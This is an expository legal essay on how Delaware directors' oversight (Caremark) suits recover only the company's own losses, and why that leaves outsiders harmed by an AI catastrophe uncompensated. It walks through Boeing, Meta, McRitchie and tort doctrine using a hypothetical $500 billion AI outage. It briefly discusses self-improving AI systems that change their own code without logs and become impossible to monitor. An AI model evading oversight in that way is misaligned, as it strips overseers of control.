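# The corporate-loss requirement in directors' oversight suits when AI harm falls on outsiders

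## Suits on the company's behalf and the directors' duty of oversight

In American corporate law, a derivative suit is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on behalf of a company, usually against its directors. If the shareholder wins, the money goes to the company. Some derivative suits accuse directors of failing to oversee the company. Directors who set up no way of hearing about a serious danger, or who heard about it and knowingly did nothing, may have to repay the company for the resulting losses. Lawyers call these oversight suits, or Caremark suits, after the 1996 decision that gave the duty of oversight its modern form.

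Shareholders in an oversight suit can recover only what the company itself loses through fines, settlements, costs and lost value. This limit matters most when outsiders suffer most of the injury, as they probably would in a catastrophic failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, and in particular from its Court of Chancery, where judges decide corporate disputes without juries.

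### Who owns the claim

Ordinarily only the injured person can sue. In an example from Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* (2025), a dean steals a professor's lunch. Only the professor can bring the claim, and may well choose not to, to avoid upsetting the dean. A company is a legal person with claims of its own, so when a director takes money from its treasury, the right to sue belongs to the company. That right is an asset, and the board manages it like the company's other assets. But the board may be biased when it decides whether to sue its own members. Where there is good reason to expect bias, courts let a shareholder enforce the company's claim.

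A theft from the company's treasury also makes every share worth a little less, so it can look like an injury to the shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court settled how to decide whether such claims belong to the company or its shareholders in *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004). Two shareholders of an investment bank had sued over a 22-day delay in closing its takeover by Credit Suisse, seeking the time value of the $90 a share that they received late. The lower court had asked whether they suffered a "special injury", distinct from that of other shareholders. It found that the delay had affected all shareholders equally and concluded that the claim was at most the company's.

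Chief Justice Veasey threw that test out and put two questions in its place. Who suffered the alleged harm, the company or the shareholders individually? And who would receive the recovery? A shareholder who cannot win without showing an injury to the company has a derivative claim, and any damages go to the company. (The two men turned out to have no claim of either sort. The delay had done the bank no harm, and they had no right to payment yet when the companies agreed to postpone the closing.)

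When mismanagement lowers the share price, shareholders lose money through their stake in the company, so any repayment must go to the company rather than directly to them. A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must also keep the shares for as long as the case lasts and get a judge's approval for any settlement. Before suing, the shareholder must ask the board to bring the claim itself or show that asking would be futile. This is called the demand requirement, and it can end a case before the court considers damages.

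The *Tooley* test covers only harm to the company or its shareholders. A bystander hurt by the company's product may have a claim against the company under ordinary accident law, but a derivative suit pays the bystander nothing.

### How directors came to owe a duty to watch

For a long time directors could defend themselves by saying they hadn't known about wrongdoing. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), employees of a manufacturing company had broken the antitrust laws, causing the company losses. Nobody claimed that the directors knew about the violations, but the shareholders argued that they should have known. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, holding that directors had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" against their own staff unless they had some cause for suspicion.

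Allen (1996) narrowed that ruling in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, the opinion that gave rise to the modern duty of oversight. Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It had paid doctors under consulting contracts and research grants, and prosecutors charged that some of the money was really for referring patients, which federal law forbids when the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid are paying. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid roughly $250 million to governments, insurers and others. Shareholders sued to make the directors pay that sum back. The two sides settled for compliance reforms and no money, so the judge had only to decide whether the settlement was fair. He thought it was, because the shareholders would very probably have lost.

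Allen read *Graham* to mean only that directors who have no grounds to suspect deception may assume that their employees are honest. It did not excuse a board from finding out what was going on. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise without timely information, and that the 1991 federal sentencing guidelines had raised the penalties for corporate crime while offering reductions to companies with compliance programs. The Delaware Supreme Court had also come to take the board's role more seriously in a series of takeover cases. Directors therefore had to try in good faith to ensure that the company had a reporting system that could inform the board about legal compliance and business performance. They could decide how detailed to make it. They would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system, and only if that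 failure had caused the loss. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty and divided it in two, as *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Ryan Bubb and Gabriel Cohen, 2026) recounts. On the paper's account, directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to put any reporting system in place, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Shareholders bringing the second kind of claim usually argue that the board ignored warnings, which lawyers call red flags. For either kind of claim, they must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Bad faith here means knowing this, and even gross negligence is not enough.

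*Stone* also moved oversight from the duty of care to the duty of loyalty. As a result, an oversight claim is harder to prove than a claim of carelessness, but the company cannot waive it in advance. A Delaware company's charter may free directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

The duty had little practical force for two decades, until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In early 2015, a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, one of the country's largest ice cream makers, killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Its board had no food-safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to pass food-safety reports to the directors. Managers had reported to the board on general operations and the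 company had met regulatory requirements, but the court did not consider either to be a board-level system for monitoring food safety. Ice cream was Blue Bell's only product, which made its safety "essential and mission critical". The court was willing to infer bad faith from the absence of any effort by the board to monitor it, and let the suit proceed. Because the suit was derivative, any damages would have gone to Blue Bell and not to the families of the dead.

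In the 2023 McDonald's litigation, Vice Chancellor Laster explained that a shareholder need not prove that a risk was "mission critical", or central to the business, though centrality matters as evidence. If directors made no effort to monitor a central legal risk, a judge may infer bad faith. If the risk was peripheral, the shareholder needs separate facts showing conscious neglect. Bubb and Cohen point out that such facts are scarce because a board that never thought about a risk leaves no record of having decided to ignore it.

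Directors can also be liable even when the risk is not central to the company's business. Directors who knowingly have the company break the law for profit are disloyal to it, even if the lawbreaking makes money. The Court of Chancery stated this principle most plainly in a 2011 case about Massey Energy, whose chief executive, according to the shareholders, had openly flouted mine-safety rules.

### Disasters that break no law

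The 1996 opinion called for directors to be informed about both the company's legal compliance and its business, but judges have since enforced the duty almost entirely for legal compliance. Bubb and Cohen call this the illegality prerequisite. In practice, an oversight claim succeeds only if the company violated some law outside corporate law, and a board that fails to monitor a ruinous but lawful risk usually faces no liability. Their example is the board's inattention before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

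Courts began narrowing the duty of oversight in 2009, when Chancellor Chandler dismissed a suit against Citigroup's directors. Shareholders had alleged after the financial crisis that the directors failed to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. Chandler reasoned that oversight duties were not meant to make directors personally liable for misjudging business risk, though he allowed that such a claim might succeed on some set of facts. Bubb and Cohen argue that he could have dismissed the case without distinguishing business risk from other risks, since Citigroup had a board committee for risk and the warnings were about the mortgage market generally. Vice Chancellor Will applied the same distinction in a 2023 case about the insurer ProAssurance, writing that when the only red flags concern business risk, directors may decide how to respond and whether to respond at all. Every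 claim about a missing reporting system that has survived a motion to dismiss has involved legal compliance.

It is sensible to treat business risks and legal compliance differently, because boards exist to choose among lawful risks and have no discretion to break the law. A judge who knows how a business risk turned out is also badly placed to say whether it was worth taking. But this doesn't explain why directors should be excused for not knowing about a risk. Directors who never learned that their company was risking ruin did not choose that risk, and their shareholders lose just as much whether or not the company broke the law. For this reason, Bubb and Cohen would replace the single duty of oversight with two, one for business risks and one for legal compliance, each with its own standard of fault and measure of damages.

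Their account describes a pattern in the decisions that no court has announced as a rule. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock said he could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable over business risk alone, but he dismissed the suit before him. Attackers had broken into the system SolarWinds used to send out software updates, and through it had entered the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity. The court held that, without a statute or regulation on the point, how hard a company should work to keep criminals out was a question of business risk. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal. *Bingle* is perhaps the decided case closest to an AI accident, because a software failure at one firm spread to a great many others.

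Whether any law governs how an AI developer manages risk therefore matters a good deal. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an essay on AI systems that modify the process by which they improve, cites California's SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state periodic summaries of their risk assessments. A board that ignored those duties would be ignoring positive law, so the claim would look less like *Bingle*. Ignoring the risk-management guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, would not have the same effect, because compliance is voluntary. Even SB 53 may not close the gap, because duties to publish and report are different from a ban on releasing a dangerous system. A developer could conceivably meet all of them and still cause a disaster.

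### What Boeing's shareholders could not show

A violation of law does not suffice either. The best recent illustration involves Boeing, whose shareholders had already succeeded in one oversight suit. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders brought an oversight suit, which survived a motion to dismiss in 2021 because the board had given no committee direct responsibility for airplane safety and had no regular process for hearing about it. The settlement brought the company $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, give its directors more safety reports, and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

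On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet over Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries and the plane landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets, then closed the panel without putting the bolts back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the job. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement under which it had avoided prosecution over the crashes.

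Public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued twenty-five current and former directors and officers. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) presented the case as a chance for the court to expand liability, on the theory that directors should face stiffer consequences when their company misbehaves, reforms and then fails again. The funds had used a Delaware statute that gives shareholders access to corporate records, and they devoted 95 pages of their complaint to board reports that they said contained dozens of red flags.

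The shareholders lost on 13 August 2026. Since they had never asked the board to sue, they had to show that asking would have been futile because a majority of directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, found no such likelihood. Many of the supposed red flags concerned business risk, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic and delayed work on the assembly line. Others were legal matters, but the shareholders could not connect them to what the directors knew. For instance, the board had heard that the FAA had opened investigations and issued formal notices, but the shareholders could not show that it knew these concerned records of removed parts, the kind of record missing in the door-plug case. Still others, such as debris left inside aircraft, failed because a warning has to resemble the disaster that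 followed, and the shareholders had not shown a link to the blowout.

To a lay reader, the closest call may be what Boeing called stamping, in which employees certified manufacturing steps as complete without meeting the requirements. Managers listed the problem among high-priority risks in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 they also told the board's committees that the rate had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn took this to show a company working on a problem, with training and analysis under way and no need for the board to step in, though it could also be taken as notice of continuing violations. A remedy's failure is not evidence of bad faith. She was also unpersuaded that the board had knowingly set production targets the factories could not lawfully meet, partly because managers had repeatedly delayed increases when problems arose.

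Her worry about the alternative deserves weight. Boeing's safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. If every report to it could later be used as proof that directors ignored a warning, they would have a reason to ask for fewer reports, which would defeat the purpose of the duty. The drawback is that a board that listens diligently is almost immune, even if it hears that things are not improving. In 2021 the shareholders could point to the lack of a board safety committee, but by 2026 there was one, with minutes and slides, largely because of the first suit. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm defended the directors, note that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the funds cannot bring a better-drafted version of the same claim in that court.

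### AI, and an invented accident

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, reported that as of 14 May 2026 no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, so any prediction of how one would rule relies on analogy. The Stanford Law School essay argues that safety and control could plausibly count as "mission critical" for a company whose core product depends on self-improving AI, though it concedes that no court has held this. The Blue Bell case involved immediate physical danger and an established regulator, and Delaware judges have not automatically extended its reasoning to software. According to the essay, the claim would be strongest if advisers told the directors that particular design choices, such as letting a system change its own code without keeping logs, would make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors went ahead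 without asking for controls. Officers could face the same claim within their own areas of responsibility, since the McDonald's litigation established that they also owe a duty of oversight.

Suppose a Delaware company that develops AI systems has net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $80 billion. It releases a system that disables hospitals and payment networks for a week, causing $500 billion in harm to people and businesses outside the company.

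If the developer's board had a safety committee that met every month and heard that managers were dealing with the problem, the Boeing decision would count against the shareholders. If the release violated no statute or regulation, *Bingle* would count against them. Even if they overcame both decisions, because the board had no reporting on the danger and the release was illegal, they would still be suing on the company's behalf. The patients and shopkeepers who bore the $500 billion are neither the developer nor its shareholders, and the directors would owe, at most, the developer's own loss from that week.

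## Which losses belong to the company

After a disaster, a company may pay fines, settle with the people it hurt, hire lawyers or repair its product. It may also lose customers, and its share price may fall. Some of these losses are much easier to prove than others. Delaware judges have seldom had to decide which of them count in an oversight suit, because nearly all such suits end in dismissal or settlement. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), the first to reach trial was a case about Facebook in July 2025, and the parties settled before the judge could rule. Most of what lawyers know about the company's loss therefore comes from complaints that judges allowed to proceed and from settlement amounts.

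### Fines, settlements and a business sold at a loss

The simplest kind of loss is money the company has already paid to someone else. Allen itemized several such payments in the Caremark case. In June 1995 the company agreed to pay $29 million in criminal fines, $129.9 million for civil claims over its payment practices, and $3.5 million for alleged violations of federal drug law. It also agreed to donate $2 million to a grant program for AIDS care. In March 1996 its board approved another $98.5 million for private insurers, who believed similar practices had cost them money. These items total about $263 million, slightly more than the opinion's round figure of $250 million.

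Some of this money was paid as punishment and some as compensation to outsiders. The difference doesn't matter in a derivative suit, because Caremark paid all of it, including the donation. The directors had moved to dismiss each version of the complaint. They maintained that they would have won on two grounds if the case had not settled, neither of which concerned the loss. One was that the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue, and the other was that Caremark's charter freed directors from paying damages for carelessness.

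The company's loss can also keep growing after the shareholders sue. Caremark's shareholders had already signed their settlement with the directors when the private insurers came forward in December 1995. Paying the insurers raised the company's bill by about 60 percent.

In their last complaint, the shareholders added two more losses. They alleged that the indictments had led to large legal fees and had forced Caremark to sell its home infusion business, which gave patients intravenous treatment at home, for less than it was worth. Caremark had agreed to sell the business for about $310 million. Baxter, Caremark's former parent company, had bought it for $586 million in 1987. The difference of about $276 million is larger than all the fines and settlements together.

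Legal fees can be counted from the lawyers' bills, but a loss on the sale is much harder to measure. Baxter had paid the $586 million five years before Caremark became a separate company, and the business might have lost value between that purchase and the sale for reasons unrelated to the prosecution. To recover anything for the sale, the shareholders would have had to show what a buyer would have paid without the indictment. The case settled, so Allen never had to decide whether they could.

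Any loss of business is hard to measure. Caremark drew a substantial part of its revenue from insurers and from Medicare and Medicaid, and the authorities let it stay in those public programs in return for its guilty plea and payments. If they had expelled it, the company itself would have lost the revenue, but someone would have had to estimate how much it would otherwise have earned, and for how many years.

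### Trust, reputation and share price

*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) concerned a complaint based largely on losses that nobody had yet estimated in dollars. Shareholders alleged that from 2015 to 2020 the directors ignored signs that the company tolerated sexual harassment. The harassed employees had claims of their own, and in October 2016 more than a dozen of them filed complaints with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The shareholders had to describe the same events as an injury to McDonald's, so they said that the company had faced employee lawsuits, lost its employees' trust and damaged its reputation.

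A company that loses trust may have to pay more to hire and keep staff, and a bad reputation can drive away customers. But an expert would have to estimate either loss, and the other side would dispute the estimate. McDonald's losses would have been harder to estimate because its franchisees, which are separate businesses, employed about two million people, while the company itself employed just over 200,000. Harassment in a franchised restaurant would hurt McDonald's mainly through its brand.

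Laster dismissed the claim without needing any estimate. He agreed that the directors knew of a problem by the end of 2018. By then there had been another round of complaints, a strike in ten cities and an inquiry from a senator. The board had also learned that the head of human resources had pulled an employee onto his lap at a company party, in front of more than thirty colleagues. But in 2019 the directors worked with managers to hire consultants, revise the company's policies and start new training. Because they had responded, Laster could not infer bad faith.

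He did state the underlying principle broadly, saying that directors act disloyally if they consciously ignore evidence that the company "is suffering or will suffer harm". That wording doesn't limit harm to fines and settlements, so a damaged reputation could presumably qualify, but it is unclear whether a judge would ever award money for one in an oversight suit.

The shareholders' second claim concerned money that plainly belonged to the company. The board had dismissed the chief executive "without cause", which let him keep millions of dollars in pay that he might otherwise have lost. This claim also failed, because judges do not second-guess a decision that directors make in good faith, even if it was wrong and cost the company money.

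Lawyers call the damage that an oversight suit requires "corporate trauma". According to the National Law Review, the warning that directors ignored in a red-flag case must have been a proximate cause of some trauma that did the company great damage. Lawyers can disagree about what qualifies. In another suit against Facebook's parent, now called Meta, several investment funds alleged that the company's leaders had failed to protect users from human trafficking and child sexual exploitation. At a hearing reported in *Lawyers for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg seek dismissal of lawsuit* (Chase, 2024), Meta's lawyer argued that the company had suffered no corporate trauma and that the funds were speculating about future losses. The funds pointed to sharp falls in the share price after press reports, "massive legal defense costs" and harm to Meta's reputation.

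The funds were suing on Meta's behalf, so the injuries to the abused children could not count as Meta's loss. *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue* (Montgomery, 2024) reports that in June 2024 the court paused the case until suits seeking damages directly from Meta in Texas and California were over. Those suits may show much of what Meta has lost.

The fall in share price is the most debatable item on the funds' list. At least one oversight claim based on such a fall has survived a motion to dismiss in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Shareholders of Clovis Oncology, a drug company, alleged that its directors had failed to oversee a clinical trial of its drug Roci and had then let the company mislead investors about how well the drug worked. The corporate trauma they described was a sudden fall in the total value of the company's shares.

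That ruling doesn't mean directors would owe the company the full drop in its market value. A company's shares belong to its shareholders, and the company itself pays nothing when their price drops. Usually the price falls because investors expect the company to pay fines, fight lawsuits or sell less. Suppose investors learn that a company will have to pay a $1 billion fine, and its shares lose $1 billion in value that day. When the company later pays the fine, it has still lost only $1 billion. A court that awarded both the fine and the drop in share value would count the same loss twice.

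Some falls in share price reflect no loss to the company. If a company has exaggerated how well its drug works, its share price is too high, and part of the later fall only corrects that. People who bought at the inflated price have lost money, but they were injured as buyers, and securities law may give them a claim of their own. A fall in price is therefore better treated as evidence of the company's other losses than as a separate loss. It can be especially useful as evidence of lost business and reputation, which are hard to measure in any other way.

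### The suit over Facebook users' data

The privacy suit against Facebook's directors came closer than any other to making a judge calculate the company's loss. In 2012 Facebook agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection regulator, to stop collecting and sharing users' personal data without their consent. Shareholders sued after news emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had secretly obtained data on tens of millions of users. They said the company had repeatedly broken its agreement with the FTC.

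In early court filings, quoted by the Daily Maverick, investors listed public scrutiny, billions of dollars in lost market value, fines and costs, and government inquiries around the world. By the time of the trial they seem to have concentrated on money that the company had paid out. WHYY's *Settlement reached in investors’ lawsuit against Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* describes an FTC penalty of $5.1 billion, significant fines in Europe and a $725 million privacy settlement with users. The shareholders wanted Zuckerberg and others to reimburse the company for the penalty and its other legal costs, which they put at $8 billion or more. (Some reports give the amount as at least $7 billion.)

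The plaintiffs also argued that the directors had agreed to pay the FTC too much in order to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability (Insurance Journal, 2025). If so, the excess was the company's loss regardless of how well the board had supervised privacy, because the company had spent its own money to benefit Zuckerberg.

In a third claim, the shareholders accused Zuckerberg and several others of selling shares on inside information and asked for their profits. According to SecurityWeek, the judge dismissed this claim against several of them but not against Zuckerberg. A director who trades on the company's secrets can be required to give up his profits even if the company lost nothing, so this claim did not depend on a corporate loss. But it does little to extend the oversight duty, because a director who only failed to monitor the company has made no such profit.

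The main claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2023. The judge, again Laster, called the complaint "encyclopedic and specific" and said it described directors who were on notice of lawbreaking, according to News4JAX's *Delaware judge refuses to dismiss Facebook shareholder suit over user data privacy* (2023). The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and was due to last eight days, but the parties announced a settlement on the second day.

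The amount stayed secret until November, when court filings showed that the defendants had agreed to pay Meta $190 million. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the money came from liability insurance for directors and officers. One of the pension funds behind the suit called it the second-largest settlement of a derivative case in Delaware's history. It was less than 2.5 percent of the $8 billion the shareholders had sought. Their lawyers planned to ask for up to 30 percent of the settlement, plus $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta with about $128 million if granted in full. The board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. The court approved the settlement in April 2026.

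None of the $190 million was for the people whose data Cambridge Analytica took. Users had settled their own case for $725 million, which counted in the shareholders' suit only as a cost to Meta. If the users had recovered nothing, the shareholders could have claimed $725 million less.

The case settled, so no judge decided which of these losses the directors were liable for. The settlement also left open whether to subtract what Facebook had earned from the data, though investors had alleged that directors tolerated the violations because of the billions they brought in from advertising and data sales. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) treats how to calculate damages for a company that profited from skirting regulations as an unresolved policy question.

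### Harm to shareholders' other investments

James McRitchie, another Meta shareholder, complained that the company was making money in ways that damaged the wider economy, and so hurt its own shareholders through their investments in other companies. He did not claim that Meta itself had lost anything. Laster (2024) rejected the argument in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*.

McRitchie started from the standard statement that directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders. Prudent investors spread their money across many companies, and Meta's stockholders fitted that description. Institutions held 75 percent of its publicly traded shares in June 2023, and the law requires many of them to diversify. Over time, the value of a broad portfolio depends more on the economy than on any one company. An investor who owns a slice of a thousand companies is worse off if Meta earns an extra $1 billion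 in a way that costs the others $2 billion. McRitchie concluded that directors who serve their stockholders must do what is best for the economy as a whole.

McRitchie relied on news reports based on Meta's internal documents as evidence of such costs. Company research had found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and staff had warned that a change to Facebook's algorithm made the site an angrier place. He alleged that Meta's risk management system covered such harms only if they threatened Meta itself. When shareholders proposed that the company study these harms, the board opposed the proposal and cited $5 billion of spending on safety. In 2021 Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares.

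McRitchie also presented this as an oversight claim. He said Meta's board had no system for monitoring the damage the company did to its shareholders' portfolios and had ignored red flags in the press. If he had won, directors would have had to watch for a good deal of harm to outsiders.

Laster held that "its stockholders" means people who own shares in that particular company, in their capacity as owners of those shares. He called this the single-firm model and thought it so basic that no Delaware court had ever needed to spell it out. Shareholders entrust their capital to the company, and its directors undertake to protect that capital and make it grow. The directors have no responsibility for whatever else the shareholders own. American courts have taken this approach since the first half of the nineteenth century. Delaware Supreme Court decisions also depend on it, so Laster, as a trial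 judge, could not have changed the rule even if McRitchie had convinced him.

Although Laster ruled for Meta, he found irrelevant its arguments that the complaint showed no fall in global economic output and that its own share price had gone up. McRitchie claimed that portfolios were worth less than they would have been if Meta had behaved differently, which could be true even in a growing economy. The waiver of damages in Meta's charter would not have helped the directors either if McRitchie had been right about whom they served, which was the question that decided the case.

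Laster also doubted that the change would be an improvement. He cited work by two law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, on investors who own shares in every company in an industry. Such investors do best if the companies stop competing, produce less and charge more, at customers' expense. A duty to diversified investors could therefore encourage some harm to outsiders as well as discourage it. Richard Booth, another legal scholar Laster cited, had raised the practical objection that shareholders hold many different portfolios, and managers would have no way of knowing which to favor.

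Laster thought McRitchie's best argument was about externalities, the effects of an activity on people other than those who carry it out. A factory may choose a cheap, dirty process because its owners keep all the extra profit while the neighbors bear most of the pollution. Laster accepted that this was a serious problem but thought corporate law "the wrong tool for the job". Governments can ban the activity, tax it or subsidize an alternative. Corporate law then supports them by treating directors as disloyal if they knowingly break those rules for profit. Laster contrasted this with a theory he called "law as price", under which a company may break a regulation whenever the profit exceeds the penalty. He doubted that Delaware could do much more, since it is a small state and companies that disliked its rules could incorporate elsewhere.

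This is a reasonable division of labor where regulation exists. But if no statute forbids a dangerous activity, directors have no rule to break, and neither corporate law nor regulation helps the people it harms. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Laster quoted at length, used to give much the same answer as Laster and call for stronger regulation. After leaving the bench he grew more sympathetic to reforming corporate law itself, a change Laster acknowledged in a footnote. His view shifted partly because he thought companies were using their power to weaken the political process that was supposed to restrain them. That objection is hard to answer if legislatures are supposed to remedy externalities.

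Even if McRitchie had won, directors' duties would have covered only part of the harm to outsiders. In the hypothetical AI accident, which causes $500 billion of damage outside the developer, a duty to diversified investors would cover losses at listed hospital chains and payment companies. It would not cover losses to patients, public hospitals and family shops, except to the extent that those losses lowered the stock market.

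### Public benefit corporations

Laster pointed out that founders who agreed with McRitchie could write his rule into their company's charter, and he drafted some clauses for them. Companies that want their directors to consider more than profit can instead use Delaware's public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names some benefit to the public. Under the statute that Laster quoted, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people "materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the benefit named in the charter.

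If the AI developer were a public benefit corporation, its directors would have to weigh the interests of patients and shopkeepers before releasing the system. But under the statute, directors owe those people no duty on account of their interests, so the patients and shopkeepers could not sue the directors for weighing their interests badly. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares can sue. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2 percent. The invented developer has net assets of $80 billion. At that value, a 2 percent stake would be worth $1.6 billion, so only its largest investors could realistically sue if its shares were not listed.

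Those investors would then face a standard that directors can easily meet. Directors satisfy it if their decision was informed, they had no conflict of interest, and a person of sound judgment could have approved the decision. The company's charter can also waive damages in advance for directors with no conflict of interest who fail to balance properly, because that failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under the waiver unless the charter says otherwise. The charter cannot waive damages for a true oversight claim.

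Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business as one in October 2025. Their boards must therefore consider outsiders in a way that an ordinary company's board need not, and a shareholder with a large enough stake could ask a judge to enforce this requirement. The duty of oversight applies to these boards too, but the requirement to consider outsiders does not make an outsider's injury a loss to the company.

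## How harm to outsiders becomes a cost to the company

An outsider's injury costs the company money only when someone makes it pay or its customers leave. Injured people can sue alone or as a group, governments can sue or impose fines, and business customers can claim under their contracts. None of these options is available to everyone who was hurt. The company's loss therefore depends on who was harmed and the type of harm, as well as the amount.

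### Suing for an injury

American tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. AI developers already owe this duty, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the developer owed the duty, was careless, and through its carelessness caused an injury the law compensates. A victim who cannot prove all of this bears the loss.

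Industry standards can help to prove carelessness even when they are voluntary. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Victims of an AI accident could cite the NIST guidance on AI risk to show that the developer was careless.

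When an AI system causes harm, it can be harder to identify who was careless. Traditionally a company is liable for wrongs that its people commit, as Petrin (2026) explains in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*. In Canada and Britain, that is the only basis for holding it liable for an accident, except in cases of strict liability. But an AI system may do something that nobody at the company intended, understood or could have foreseen, which leaves no human wrong to attribute to the company. Some American courts have combined the acts or knowledge of many employees and treated the total as the company's own. Petrin favors building on that approach, so that a court could ask whether the business as a whole fell below a proper standard of care.

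He expects true gaps in liability to be rare, because most harm can be traced to some failure in design, training, testing, warnings or supervision. A gap remains if everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, or if the law requires intent or knowledge that no person or company had. Such gaps protect directors as well as the company, because if the company owes its victims nothing, shareholders have no payment to recover from the directors.

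Petrin's survey of the cases suggests that judges can decide these cases under existing law. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. An American court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT. Judges have generally declined to hold developers liable merely for releasing a system known to make mistakes, and have looked at what warnings the developers gave and how much care they took. In Florida, a federal judge found that the companies behind a chatbot owed a duty of care to a child who had died by suicide, and the case later settled. In all of these cases, the judges examined the company's conduct, not whether the AI system itself was at fault.

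Victims must also show that the company's conduct caused their injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Even when the system is known, other companies may have modified, supplied or deployed it. In the invented accident, the family of a patient who died during the hospital outage would have to show that the patient would have lived without the outage. The developer could reply that the illness would have been fatal anyway, or that the hospital should have had a backup.

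If a criminal misuses the system, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that this defense usually fails if the misuse was foreseeable, and AI companies' own public warnings make it hard to call misuse unforeseeable. But courts have sometimes protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought liability would be bad policy. Each state has its own tort law, so the same misuse could cost a developer a great deal in one state and nothing in another.

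Strict liability would let victims recover without proving carelessness. American courts impose it for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are reluctant to add others. Petrin doubts that it would suit AI in general, because the danger varies widely between uses. Even then, victims would still have to prove that the system caused their injuries.

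### Lost trade and small losses

Some victims can prove carelessness and causation and still recover nothing because of the kind of loss they suffered. Under the economic loss rule, a person who loses only money, with no bodily injury or damage to property, generally cannot sue a stranger for negligence. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), New York's highest court applied this principle and held that a Manhattan delicatessen could not recover the income it lost when it had to close for five weeks after part of a nearby office tower's wall collapsed.

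The shopkeepers in the invented accident would probably fail for the same reason. They lost a week of card sales, but the accident didn't damage their property. States differ on how strictly they apply the rule, but without it there would be no obvious point at which to cut off liability. A shop that sells nothing for a week orders less from its suppliers, who then spend less themselves. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability for large disasters because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair. They add that accident law copes badly with harms such as interference in an election, which may not injure any particular person.

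Other losses are recoverable in principle but too small to justify an individual lawsuit. A household that couldn't pay for groceries one afternoon might lose $50. A class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position, can make such claims worth bringing. A state can also sue in its own name.

A state can recover far more from a company than private plaintiffs do. Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed by a law firm suing Google over the use of people's voices, lists what it says Google has already paid over biometric and voice data. Three settlements with private plaintiffs totaled about $177 million. Texas obtained $1.375 billion, nearly eight times as much, on claims that Google had captured people's voiceprints and face measurements.

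### How opioid distributors came to pay

The opioid litigation is a strong example of a widespread public harm that became an enormous cost to companies. Drug distributors shipped painkillers to pharmacies, and the harm came later, through prescriptions, diversion to illegal buyers and addiction. State and local governments sued the distributors, whereas an individual plaintiff would have had to trace an injury back through all of those steps.

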